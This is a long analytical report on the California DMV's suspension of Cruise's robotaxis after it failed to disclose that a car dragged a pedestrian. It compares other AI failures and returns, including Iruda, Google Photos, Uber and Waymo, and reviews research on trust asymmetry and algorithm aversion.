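Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. It concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards government. It also considered the dispute over which video the DMV saw irrelevant, because Cruise should have said aloud that its car had dragged the woman.

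Quinn Emanuel's main argument against a cover-up was that Cruise was unlikely to have hidden from the DMV what it sent to NHTSA the same day. This is a good argument against a company-wide plan to conceal the dragging, but a weaker defence of individual employees who noticed that officials had missed something important and kept quiet.

The review also had serious limits. Cruise and GM were both Quinn Emanuel's clients. The firm did not interview any regulators, so it knew their side mainly from documents and what Cruise's staff remembered. Some contractors who had been at the scene declined to talk after Cruise laid them off, and others did not reply. The firm was still reading documents when Cruise published the report.

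In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that the review covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. The omission is strange because Cruise added the dragging to its third report to NHTSA at GM's urging. Smith also criticised the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, which hide even the number of cameras on the car. His harshest criticism was of Cruise's dealings with the press, and he argued that its misleading of the public became intentional at some point.

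In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, the criminal charge included intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation.

The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's broad conclusion that nobody had tried to mislead regulators. It does not settle the dispute with the DMV, because the charge concerned a written report to a different agency. When Cruise published the review in January 2024, it summarised the finding more narrowly, as applying to its oral briefings on 3 October, and that narrower finding could still be true.

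### What the suspension order required

On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test driverless cars and to deploy them to the public. It cited four legal grounds, two for each permit.

| Permit | Ground concerning the cars | Ground concerning the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment | The cars were not safe for the public's operation | Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
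| Driverless testing | Public safety required an immediate suspension | Cruise's acts or omissions made its testing an unreasonable risk |

In its order on the testing permit, the DMV said that the crash had involved a car in public service, but that Cruise's test cars might also respond unsafely to a pedestrian. It also said that Cruise's silence at the meeting on 3 October had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. Formally, the DMV could therefore have suspended both permits over either the crash or the silence alone.

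For reinstatement, the DMV required Cruise to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested its changes, and analyse whether moving off after the first stop was an unreasonable risk. Cruise also had to explain why it had not shared complete video at first, and what it had changed to ensure it would in future.

By the end of January 2024, Cruise had much of this material, including a technical analysis, a software update and a long public account of its mistakes. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had left, as had many of the leaders responsible for legal and government affairs. This did not guarantee that the DMV would be satisfied, but the conditions do not look impossible to meet.

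Cruise went further than the order, which still allowed testing with a safety driver. Within days it stopped driverless operations in every city, including in Arizona and Texas, and it later stopped supervised and manual driving too. According to the Quinn Emanuel review, safety and engineering staff had asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, and Vogt and the chief operating officer had said no. A voluntary pause then might have made the DMV's order unnecessary, although that is speculation.

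### The penalties

Cruise later paid penalties to three public bodies, all mainly for what it had failed to disclose.

In December 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to show why it should not be penalized for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. An administrative law judge at the commission asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days before the commission had the full details. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, the maximum penalty, and the commission accepted it in June 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024).

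The judge evidently expected Cruise to volunteer such an important fact on the first day. The 15 days would otherwise look a little harsh, because the commission had given Cruise until 19 October to answer its questions. IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* (2024) reported that the commission specifically criticised how slowly the company had provided the video.

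In September 2024, Cruise agreed with NHTSA to pay a $1.5 million penalty and accept at least two years of closer supervision. Cruise had to report regularly on how many cars it was running, how far they drove and whether they had drivers. It also had to meet with NHTSA every quarter, with GM's representatives present.

In November 2024 Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. According to Claims Journal (2024), prosecutors deferred the case for three years, meaning they would drop it if Cruise kept to the agreement. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reported that officials gave the company credit for its prompt internal investigation and its offer to cooperate.

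The three payments came to about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since buying it in 2016, so the fines alone cannot explain why it gave up. None of the three settlements barred Cruise from carrying passengers again. NHTSA's order required Cruise to report on the safety benchmarks it would use before expanding, which suggests the agency did not expect the company to close.

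### Cruise's attempt to return

Cruise resumed driving gradually, starting in Phoenix in spring 2024, first with people at the wheel and then with automated cars under human supervision. GM kept funding the company, announcing another $850 million in June. In September, Cruise sent mapping cars back to the San Francisco area, but Motor Authority (2024) reported that month that the company still had not said when its robotaxi service would resume.

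GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024 and expected to save more than $1 billion a year by doing so. It moved Cruise's technical staff into its own work on driver assistance.

The DMV does not appear to have restored either driverless permit, before GM's decision or since. There is also no sign that it formally refused to.

GM kept much of the technology but shifted from robotaxis to cars for private buyers, which it has since been testing. It plans to introduce driving that needs no supervision on an electric Cadillac. Selling cars to private owners would mean GM did not have to run its own fleet in every city.

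### The crash, the disclosure or the cost?

The suspension would not have happened without the crash, since there would have been nothing to disclose, but the crash does not explain the timing very well. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, and the DMV had the full video a week later, but it let the cars keep running until 24 October. The department would probably have acted sooner if it had thought from the start that the cars were an immediate danger. But its officials were still asking on 16 October why the car had moved, so they may have needed time to understand the fault.

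NHTSA had the full video the day after the crash and opened an investigation on 16 October, but it did not order the cars off the road. This suggests that a well-informed regulator could have responded less severely than California did, though the comparison is rough because NHTSA has different powers and does not issue California's permits.

Some evidence suggests that Cruise's disclosure made the DMV's response harsher. On 23 October a political consultant told Cruise that the department was furious because it did not believe it had seen the full video. The consultant had heard this from an official in the governor's office, so the account reached Cruise third-hand. But after the suspension, Cruise's chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, told a colleague that the DMV's main concern was the car's failure to distinguish a person from another object underneath it, and that the disclosure was secondary.

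The disclosure probably turned a serious investigation into an immediate suspension, but it explains less well why Cruise stayed away. Within a year, the company had replaced many of the people responsible, publicly admitted its mistakes and settled with the CPUC and NHTSA. A regulator might still have distrusted Cruise, but by then the company had done most of what one could reasonably ask.

Cost is the best explanation for GM's final decision. A robotaxi company can close without a scandal, as Argo AI did in October 2022, a year before Cruise's crash. Ford and Volkswagen, which backed the self-driving company, shut it down because Ford thought profitable driverless cars were too far away. GM could easily have reached the same conclusion about Cruise.

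GM had kept funding robotaxis for years despite the expense. The suspension made a doubtful investment worse, because Cruise lost more than a year of driverless operation while Waymo expanded. The most plausible explanation is that the crash and the incomplete disclosure shut down the service, and GM then decided that reopening it was not worth the money. If so, California's reaction was not permanent in itself, but it lasted long enough for GM to give up on the service.

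The DMV's internal messages from October 2023 would help separate the effect of the crash from that of the disclosure. If its staff were already preparing a suspension before they came to believe that Cruise had misled them, the crash was probably enough to cause it. If they were willing to let the cars keep running until then, the disclosure was decisive.

Correspondence about reinstatement would show whether the DMV was an obstacle in 2024. The department was a major obstacle if it kept finding new objections after Cruise had answered its questions well, but if Cruise had barely begun to answer them, the delay was mostly the company's own choice.

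GM's financial forecasts from before the crash would be the most useful evidence about cost. A plan to cut Cruise's funding in the summer of 2023 would suggest that the service was in trouble anyway. If the forecasts worsened only after the suspension, the competition GM blamed in 2024 was partly a result of the time Cruise had lost.

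## How often do withdrawn or suspended AI systems return?

Nobody has measured how often AI systems return after a public failure. Two research teams have collected cases of algorithms that organisations abandoned, but they studied how this happened, and their totals do not show which systems returned. The evidence therefore comes from a few well-known cases. In about half of them, the system came back in some form. In the rest, the owner usually had little to gain from bringing it back.

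### Why 24 out of 40 is not a rate

Of the 40 campaigns against algorithms that Johnson and colleagues studied, 24 ended in abandonment. Because of how the researchers chose their cases, this 60% rate cannot be generalized to all AI systems that fail in public.

The researchers began with cases they already knew from research on resistance to algorithms. They then read every incident posted in three public databases before January 2024, asked activists and academics for more examples, and searched for cases outside the United States and Europe. A case qualified only if someone had abandoned the algorithm or critics had called for it to be abandoned. They picked 40 qualifying cases that covered many fields and had enough public documents to reconstruct events. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer suggested new themes.

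The 40 cases exclude faulty systems that never provoked a campaign, which probably makes abandonment look more common than it is. The researchers relied on public documents, which favours cases with a lot of press coverage, and they found that owners were more likely to act when criticism was highly visible. They also counted a system as abandoned if at least one of the places that used it had dropped it. Some of the systems were never deployed. In New Zealand, for example, a minister halted a model for predicting which children were at risk before it was used.

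The count also leaves out returns. Johnson and colleagues treat Iruda, a South Korean chatbot that they call Lee-Luda, as abandoned, although its developer had relaunched it more than a year before they finished searching for cases. This hardly matters for their goal of understanding how campaigns succeed, but it means that at least one of the 24 systems they counted as abandoned had returned.

For *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) questioned experts and searched news reports and official documents. They found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had paused or cancelled. The list includes only systems that had stopped, so it can't be used to estimate how often systems stop. The totals also combine pauses with cancellations, although the difference matters for judging permanence.

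In 18 of the 61 cases, a government had banned or suspended a technology, usually facial recognition, apparently before using it. The researchers caution that some police forces in these cases may have tried the technology through outside companies. The other 43 systems had at least reached development, and 31 of them were in use when the government stopped them.

### Why governments cancelled their systems

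Redden and colleagues recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision, so the numbers below add up to far more than 61.

| Factor in the decision | Systems |
| --- | --- |
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it critically | 24 |
| Someone took legal action, or a city passed a ban | 19 |
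| The government worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| An official review criticised it | 12 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |
| There were problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The company stopped offering it | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The most common factor was doubt about whether the system worked. For instance, the German state of Baden-Württemberg asked outside researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, a program for predicting crime, and decided against it partly because of their review. An agency that drops a system because it doesn't work has no reason to bring it back, even if the public calms down. A lasting reaction to failure may therefore have little to do with why many of the systems on the list have not returned.

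An agency facing criticism may be more comfortable calling a system ineffective than unfair, so its explanation warrants some caution. Protest and press coverage also appear in nearly half the cases, often alongside the agency's own doubts.

### Easy to drop, easy to leave dropped

Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems that Johnson and colleagues studied. Twitter stopped using an algorithm that cropped users' photos, and Oregon's Department of Human Services dropped a tool for screening reports of child abuse. Courts and regulators took much longer, often years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before the state settled a case about an algorithm that set their care budgets.

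Stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms on which other work depended. Two days after an activist's screenshots of dieting advice from the chatbot Tessa spread on Instagram, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, announced that it would shut Tessa down. But when American courts ruled against algorithms that allocated home care, officials had to quickly find another way to assess people.

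An owner who cannot easily remove a system has a strong reason to repair it. Epic, a hospital software company, had sold a sepsis prediction tool to several hundred hospitals when outside researchers found serious flaws in it. Epic overhauled the tool, changing its inputs and what it predicted, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Johnson and colleagues classify this as a repair. A study of only withdrawn systems would exclude it and make public failure look more final than it is.

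The same dependence can keep a harmful system running for too long. Redden and colleagues describe how Australia's "robodebt" program and a similar one in Michigan both wrongly accused thousands of people of owing money for benefits, and continued for years despite critical reviews and lawsuits.

### PredPol's second life

A system dropped in one place can also stay in use elsewhere. The Los Angeles police used PredPol, a crime-prediction program, for about nine years. Leaked data showed that its predictions disproportionately targeted Black, brown and poor neighbourhoods. After the Los Angeles police stopped using it, the company behind it renamed itself Geolitica and changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing".

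Palo Alto had also dropped PredPol, but public records later revealed contracts with dozens of other American cities, many of them previously undisclosed. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property. Johnson and colleagues report that SoundThinking still maintained versions of the prediction software as of 2024.

A police department that cancels a contract ends the program's use in its own city, but it can't stop the vendor's other customers from using it. PredPol's vendor therefore didn't need to win Los Angeles back, because it could permanently lose even a famous customer and still keep most of its business.

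Some cities went further and ruled out the technology itself. In September 2020 Pittsburgh's council voted to ban predictive policing permanently, three months after the city had announced the end of its own experiment. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years from December 2023. Rite Aid had already stopped using it in 2020, and closed its last shops in 2025, so it will not resume when the ban expires.

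### Comparing individual cases

Individual cases show more clearly what happens after a system shuts down. The table covers five companies and lists Waymo twice because it has withdrawn from freeways twice.

| System and failure | Who reacted | What closed | Outcome | Time closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iruda: hateful remarks and misuse of private messages, 2020–21 | Its developer, then South Korea's privacy regulator | The chatbot | Relaunched in October 2022 | 21 months |
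| Google Photos: labelled two Black people "gorillas", 2015 | Google | Labels for gorillas and most other primates | Still blocked in 2023 | At least 8 years |
| Uber: a test car killed a pedestrian, March 2018 | Uber and the governor of Arizona | All testing on public roads | Resumed in December 2018; unit sold in December 2020 | 9 months |
| Baidu: robotaxi outage in Wuhan, March 2026 | Chinese authorities | New robotaxi licences | Licensing resumed by July 2026 | About 4 months at most |
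| Waymo: cars entered closed freeway lanes, spring 2026 | Waymo | Freeway rides | Resumed in July 2026 | About 2 months |
| Waymo: the same fault, November 2026 | California DMV | Driverless freeway driving in California | Still closed in early December 2026 | Less than a month so far |

Waymo's current restriction is too recent to count either way. Four of the other five closures ended. Tay, Galactica and Cruise's robotaxi service did not return, so including them brings the total to four returns out of eight.

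These eight cases are not enough to estimate how often an ordinary AI product returns, or how long it usually takes. Even in a random sample, four returns out of eight would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 16% to 84% (95% confidence interval). This sample is not random, because the cases are all famous, some of them because the system never came back. Three of the four returns also involve self-driving cars, an industry in which companies have spent billions and regulators issue permits that they can restore.

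The result also depends on what counts as a return. Iruda came back with the same name and personality but a different kind of language model, and Uber resumed testing in Pennsylvania but not in Arizona, where the death occurred. There would be fewer returns if the definition required the same system in the same place.

### How Iruda came back

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, released the chatbot Iruda in December 2020 with the persona of a female student in her twenties. Iruda made hateful remarks, including about gay and disabled people, and some users sent it sexual comments. Scatter Lab suspended it after 20 days.

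Iruda's design linked its offensive replies to a second scandal, over the use of private messages. Jo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion sentences from private messages on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. The company had collected them from some 600,000 people through two of its other apps. Iruda chose its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties, so users were reading what real people had written in private.

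In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had committed eight violations of the law, fined it 103.3 million won (about $74,000 at 2025 exchange rates), and ordered it to correct its practices. It did not ban the company from running a chatbot. Lee Sun-goo, a professor of technology policy at Yonsei University, later called this a simple case of data misuse that existing privacy law could handle. The narrowness of the problem probably helped Scatter Lab, because a company can correct a specific breach more easily than it can recover from a general loss of confidence.

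Scatter Lab took five days to apologise for the Iruda scandal and at first offered to delete personal data only for users who asked, according to Cho in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*. Soon afterwards, Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that once the official investigations were over, the company would destroy the whole database and the model it had trained.

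Scatter Lab released Iruda 2.0 on 27 October 2022. Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* reports that the new model wrote its own sentences and no longer repeated stored messages, and that the company had pseudonymised the personal information in its training data. The company had also added software to detect abusive users and a system for penalising them.

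Before the launch, Scatter Lab tested the chatbot for about three weeks and checked a random sample of its replies. It judged 99.56% of them safe, against a target of 99%. Roughly one reply in 230 was unsafe, so a user who received 300 replies would see at least one on average. Scatter Lab set the target and assessed the replies itself, but the target at least gave it a numerical threshold for relaunching, which Microsoft did not have for Tay.

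During the test, the average user talked to the new version about 40% more each week than to the previous model. These users were presumably the people most willing to forgive it, but an entertainment chatbot can do well without winning over everyone else.

Iruda's successor, Zeta, became far bigger. The Star's *AI chatbot that simulates intimacy growing in popularity among South Korean teens* (2025) reports that Scatter Lab nearly collapsed in 2021 and launched Zeta, an app for role-play with many characters, in 2024. Zeta had about 900,000 monthly users by August 2025. A year later it had 1.48 million, according to *청소년 유해 대화 우려에…제타, 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한* in the Seoul newspaper 세계일보.

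Scatter Lab still faced legal claims over the first failure after the relaunch. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered it to pay up to 400,000 won each to the people whose messages it had used. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the ruling as under appeal.

In October 2026 a lawmaker's office reported that Zeta's "safe mode" had generated sexual violence involving underage characters. Scatter Lab strengthened the app's filters and promised to limit teenagers to three hours a day by default. The following month, 이 (2026) reported in *애플 심사 강화에 다운 막힌 '제타'?* that Zeta had disappeared from Apple's App Store, possibly because of stricter reviews of AI content, and that the two companies were in talks. Although Apple is not a regulator, its decision has much the same effect as a suspension for people who want to install Zeta on an iPhone.

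### The label Google did not restore

Of these cases, Google Photos is the best candidate for a permanent reaction. Soon after Google released the app in May 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend as gorillas. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). The company stopped the app from using the label and promised to fix the problem.

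Eight years later, reporters tested the app with 44 images for The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the images included all of them. The only primates it recognised were lemurs, which look much less like people.

Two former employees said the original fault arose because Google had trained the software on too few photos of Black people and had not asked enough of its staff to test it. Google could correct both mistakes and may well have done so by 2023. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a related search tool, it did not name the animal but returned pictures of other gorillas. This suggests that the software could recognise gorillas but that Google did not want it to name them.

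A Google spokesman told the newspaper that the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". This is understandable, since people rarely need an app to find gorillas, and another such mistake would deeply insult the person in the photo and badly damage Google. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She also pointed out that with billions of users, even an error that affects one person in a billion will come to light.

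If Google accepts that reasoning, better software may never be enough to end the block. Greater accuracy makes the insult rarer without making the label more useful, and no system can rule out a single mistake among billions of users. Google could have kept the block in place indefinitely without deciding to make it permanent.

Google's failure seems to have affected Apple as well. In the same test, Apple's photo app also could not find most primates, and its one result for "gorilla" came from the words on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment, but it most likely wanted to avoid repeating Google's mistake. Amazon's app returned gorillas and a variety of other primates, so a less cautious policy was possible.

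It is unclear whether the block still exists, because the last good evidence is the 2023 test. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated page, says the block is still in place after nearly a decade, but describes no test. In 2026 ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* reported complaints that the app's new AI search often has trouble finding a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The block would explain this, but so would a poor search tool, which is what users were complaining about.

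### Uber's return and exit

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to take over, had been watching a video on her phone.

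Uber stopped testing in every city. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state eight days after the crash, and Uber let its California permit lapse. In May it closed its Arizona operation. But in December 2018, with Pennsylvania's approval, it resumed testing in Pittsburgh under much tighter limits. Two employees sat in each car, which kept to low speeds on a short route and did not drive at night or in the rain. In February 2020 California gave Uber a new testing permit.

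Uber's experience separates the effects of a crash from those of a company's finances, which are hard to tell apart in Cruise's case. Regulators in two states let Uber back on the road after a death for which its technology and management were partly to blame. Uber still gave up, selling its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020 and investing $400 million in the buyer. By then the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's main business, and the unit was losing a great deal of money. The crash had delayed Uber's program and damaged its credibility, but it was no longer keeping the company off the road.

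Uber stopped developing its own driverless technology, which was expensive, but it kept its original business of selling rides and can still offer driverless ones. Since 2025, passengers in Austin and Atlanta have been able to book Waymo's cars through the Uber app.

China's reaction to Baidu's outage was shorter and aimed at limiting future growth. The authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences after the company's service failed in Wuhan in March 2026, and had started again by July. Companies can survive such a freeze much more easily than the complete halt Cruise faced, because it does not in itself revoke their existing licences, so they can keep earning money and gathering data.

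### Waymo's two freeway closures

Waymo has returned from one suspension and is now in another. It began carrying passengers in driverless cars on California's freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in California and Arizona. The company's federal recall report described more than a dozen such incidents, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up as it approached roadworks and that he thought he was going to die.

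Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled the software on nearly 3,900 cars in June. On 29 July, *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported that the rides were returning. The return lasted about fifteen weeks.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November, the day of the DMV's order, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not require (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

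Waymo then filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One dealt with police officers directing traffic by hand, and the company had already finished that update. The other dealt with closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). By early December there was no sign that the DMV had lifted the restriction.

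The first return was quick partly because Waymo decided for itself when its cars were ready. The second return will probably require more evidence, since the DMV now has to agree and has already seen one set of corrections fail. Waymo has a similar problem with school buses. In November federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether a 2025 software update had failed to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations under review came after the company said the fix was in place.

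A premature return can therefore be worse than a longer absence. If Waymo had waited until its cars could handle construction zones reliably, it would have lost some revenue in the autumn but might have avoided the order. It could hardly have known how its fixes would perform on freeways without testing them there, but it could have kept safety drivers in the cars longer, as it is doing now.

### What helps a system return

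The value of what each company withdrew explains these outcomes better than anything else. Iruda had made Scatter Lab well known. Freeways matter a great deal to Waymo because, as Engadget noted, losing them changes its routes, ride times and how its prices compare with Uber's and Lyft's. Google lost almost nothing by blocking a label, Meta kept the Galactica model when it closed the demo, and Microsoft had other chatbots.

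Even a valuable product can fail to return if its owner stops funding it. Scatter Lab kept working on Iruda for 21 months, while GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after less than 14. Uber paid for a return but decided two years later that the business was not worth keeping. An owner's willingness to pay is hard to separate from the product's value, because owners pay for what they expect to be valuable. But the length of a closure clearly matters, since the owner has more chances to reconsider during a longer one.

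The evidence is mixed on whether stated conditions for return make a large difference. Cruise had written conditions for reinstatement and never returned. Google could have restored the label without anyone's permission but had not done so by 2023. After Arizona's governor suspended it indefinitely, Uber left and restarted in a state that would approve a cautious plan. Conditions probably help most when an owner already wants to return and needs to estimate the cost or persuade investors that the wait will end.

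Among these cases, candour was neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's return. Google apologised quickly and fully for the gorilla label, and Microsoft for Tay, but neither brought back what it had withdrawn. Scatter Lab was slow to apologise and had taken people's messages without proper consent, yet it brought its system back. Candour may still affect how severely a regulator reacts, as it probably did for Cruise.

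The eight completed or abandoned cases include no clear example of an owner that repaired its system, asked to bring it back and received a final refusal. The owners that made a full attempt succeeded, at least for a while, and the others stopped before completing one. This favours the view that most reactions to AI failures are temporary, although owners that expect a refusal may never ask. Waymo is now the best test of this view because it has money, a strong motive and a regulator that has told it what to prove, and lacks only a lasting repair.

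## Why can one failure outweigh many successes?

After a regulator lifts a suspension, each passenger or user still decides whether to use the system again. Psychologists have long suspected that people lose trust more easily than they regain it. If so, a developer could repair its system and satisfy every official, yet have few customers come back.

Bad news lowers trust more than comparable good news raises it, an effect psychologists call trust asymmetry. On its own, this asymmetry would only make recovery slow. A loss of trust becomes permanent if something also keeps people from seeing the good news.

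### Good and bad news about a nuclear plant

Most research on trust asymmetry goes back to *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) by Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk. He and three colleagues gave 103 college students 45 short news items about the management of an imaginary nuclear power plant in their community. Of these, 26 were good news, such as careful record-keeping, and 19 were bad news, such as poor record-keeping. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and by how much on a scale from 1 to 7.

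Slovic reported only how many students chose the most extreme ratings. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, averaged all the ratings on a scale from −7 to 7. Bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points, while good news raised it by 3.07. The gap is large, but much too small for one failure to outweigh many successes. If the effects simply added up, two average pieces of good news would more than make up for one average piece of bad news.

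The effects of individual events also varied widely around the averages. Falsified records, drunk employees and cover-ups damaged trust the most, whereas a serious accident that the plant brought under control did very little damage. Among the good news, a local board's authority to close the plant raised trust the most, and a year without problems ranked near the bottom. The students apparently cared more about honesty and outside control than about the plant's record, which fits how angry California's officials were when they thought Cruise had misled them.

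Slovic gave four reasons for the asymmetry. Bad events are easier to notice, because an accident or a lie happens at a definite time, while a day of safe operation hardly counts as an event. When people notice both good and bad events, they give the bad ones more weight. They also find sources of bad news more believable. Finally, distrust reinforces itself, because people avoid what they distrust and interpret news about it less charitably. Slovic did not think this made the public ignorant or irrational.

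The students predicted how they would react to imaginary news, one item at a time. None of them lost trust and then regained it, so we can't learn from the study how long recovery takes.

Eiser and White also found that the asymmetry depends on the kind of news. They divided Slovic's items into single events, such as an accident, and general policies, such as careful training. Bad events moved trust about twice as far as good events (5.10 points against 2.50), but the gap for policies was much smaller (4.35 against 3.64). In a small follow-up study on a scale from −3 to 3, good and bad policies had almost identical effects (1.69 and 1.68), while bad events still had nearly twice the effect of good ones.

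A developer trying to regain trust may therefore do better to announce a lasting change in how it operates, such as the remote-approval rule Koopman suggested for robotaxis, than to publicise individual successes.

### Do people believe bad news because they expect it?

Many people disliked nuclear power before they took part in any study. Bad news about a nuclear plant could therefore have had its greater effect because it was negative (negativity bias) or because it fit what they already thought (confirmation bias).

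In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) used two surveys, about the nuclear power and food industries, to test how earlier attitudes affect people's reactions to news. People who distrusted an industry at the start still trusted it less than others did after either good or bad news. In the nuclear power survey, they also found bad news more informative than good news.

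In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) separated the two explanations more directly. They asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which most of the public opposed. Bad news had the larger effect overall, as in Slovic's study. But people with clear views, for or against, mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Only people in the middle gave more weight to bad news, which suggests that negativity bias is real but matters most for the undecided.

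White and Eiser found that the asymmetry can reverse. They described the same kinds of good and bad events to participants, set in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news affected trust more than good news did in the nuclear industry, but good news had the larger effect in pharmaceuticals.

A study of a real disaster found similar results. Shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people living about 16 kilometres from a nuclear plant, and they contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes predicted their later ones very well. If one of the worst industrial accidents in history changed opinion only modestly, a chatbot's offensive tweets are unlikely to turn satisfied users against all chatbots.

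These studies suggest that a failure does the most damage when people already dislike the developer or have not yet made up their minds. Many people are usually undecided about a new technology. These findings may help explain why Galactica's lead researcher thought Meta's reputation had hurt the launch.

### How people react when an algorithm is wrong

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants made forecasts, for example about how well business students would do, and could earn money for accuracy. They chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Before choosing, some saw how the model had performed, some saw how a person had, and others saw both or neither.

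Participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) summarises this and later work. People had no clear preference between an algorithm and a human adviser when they knew nothing about how well either performed. After seeing a mistake, they reduced their reliance on the algorithm more than on the human. Berger and colleagues (2021), however, found that this difference disappeared when the algorithm could learn. A developer that improves its system after a failure may therefore regain trust more easily if people can see the improvement.

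People may react more harshly to AI failures because they judge AI by what humans find difficult. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a study that tested this in the laboratory. Participants read too much into AI's failures at tasks people find easy, and into its successes at tasks people find hard, when judging its general ability.

Several of the failures in earlier sections were of the first kind, including Google Photos' gorilla labels and the Cruise car's dragging of a pedestrian. Either mistake would suggest extraordinary incompetence in a human. Software can make such a mistake because of one narrow fault and still perform well on other tasks. But the public is sometimes right to judge a whole system by one failure, since a car that cannot handle roadworks is dangerous however well it drives elsewhere.

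People also extend their distrust from one AI system to others. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government uses of AI such as allocating disability benefits and detecting fraud. Some of the studies used real news articles. Participants learned that an algorithm or a human official had made a mistake, then judged how likely a different algorithm or official was to fail. They generalised more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another, which the researchers call algorithmic transference.

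One explanation is that people think of algorithms as much alike. In a preliminary study, 300 people rated from 1 to 7 how much they saw various agents as part of their own group. Human officials scored 5.34 on average and algorithms 1.86. People tend to see less variety in groups they don't belong to, so a failure by one member seems typical of the rest.

Judging other AI systems by one failure is often a mistake, because government agencies buy their systems from many suppliers or build their own. But it is sometimes sensible. Every Waymo car runs much the same software, so when one drives into a closed freeway lane, the others probably would too, and the company's November recalls covered its whole driverless fleet. Passengers can infer far less about one taxi driver from another's mistakes. Inferences from one company to another, such as from Cruise to Waymo, are weaker than those within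 a single fleet, and inferences from a robotaxi to a chatbot are weaker still.

Longoni and colleagues, however, cite studies in which people blamed a brand less when an algorithm caused harm than when a person did, and were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible. People can apparently blame an algorithm less than a person for a mistake and still become less willing to rely on it.

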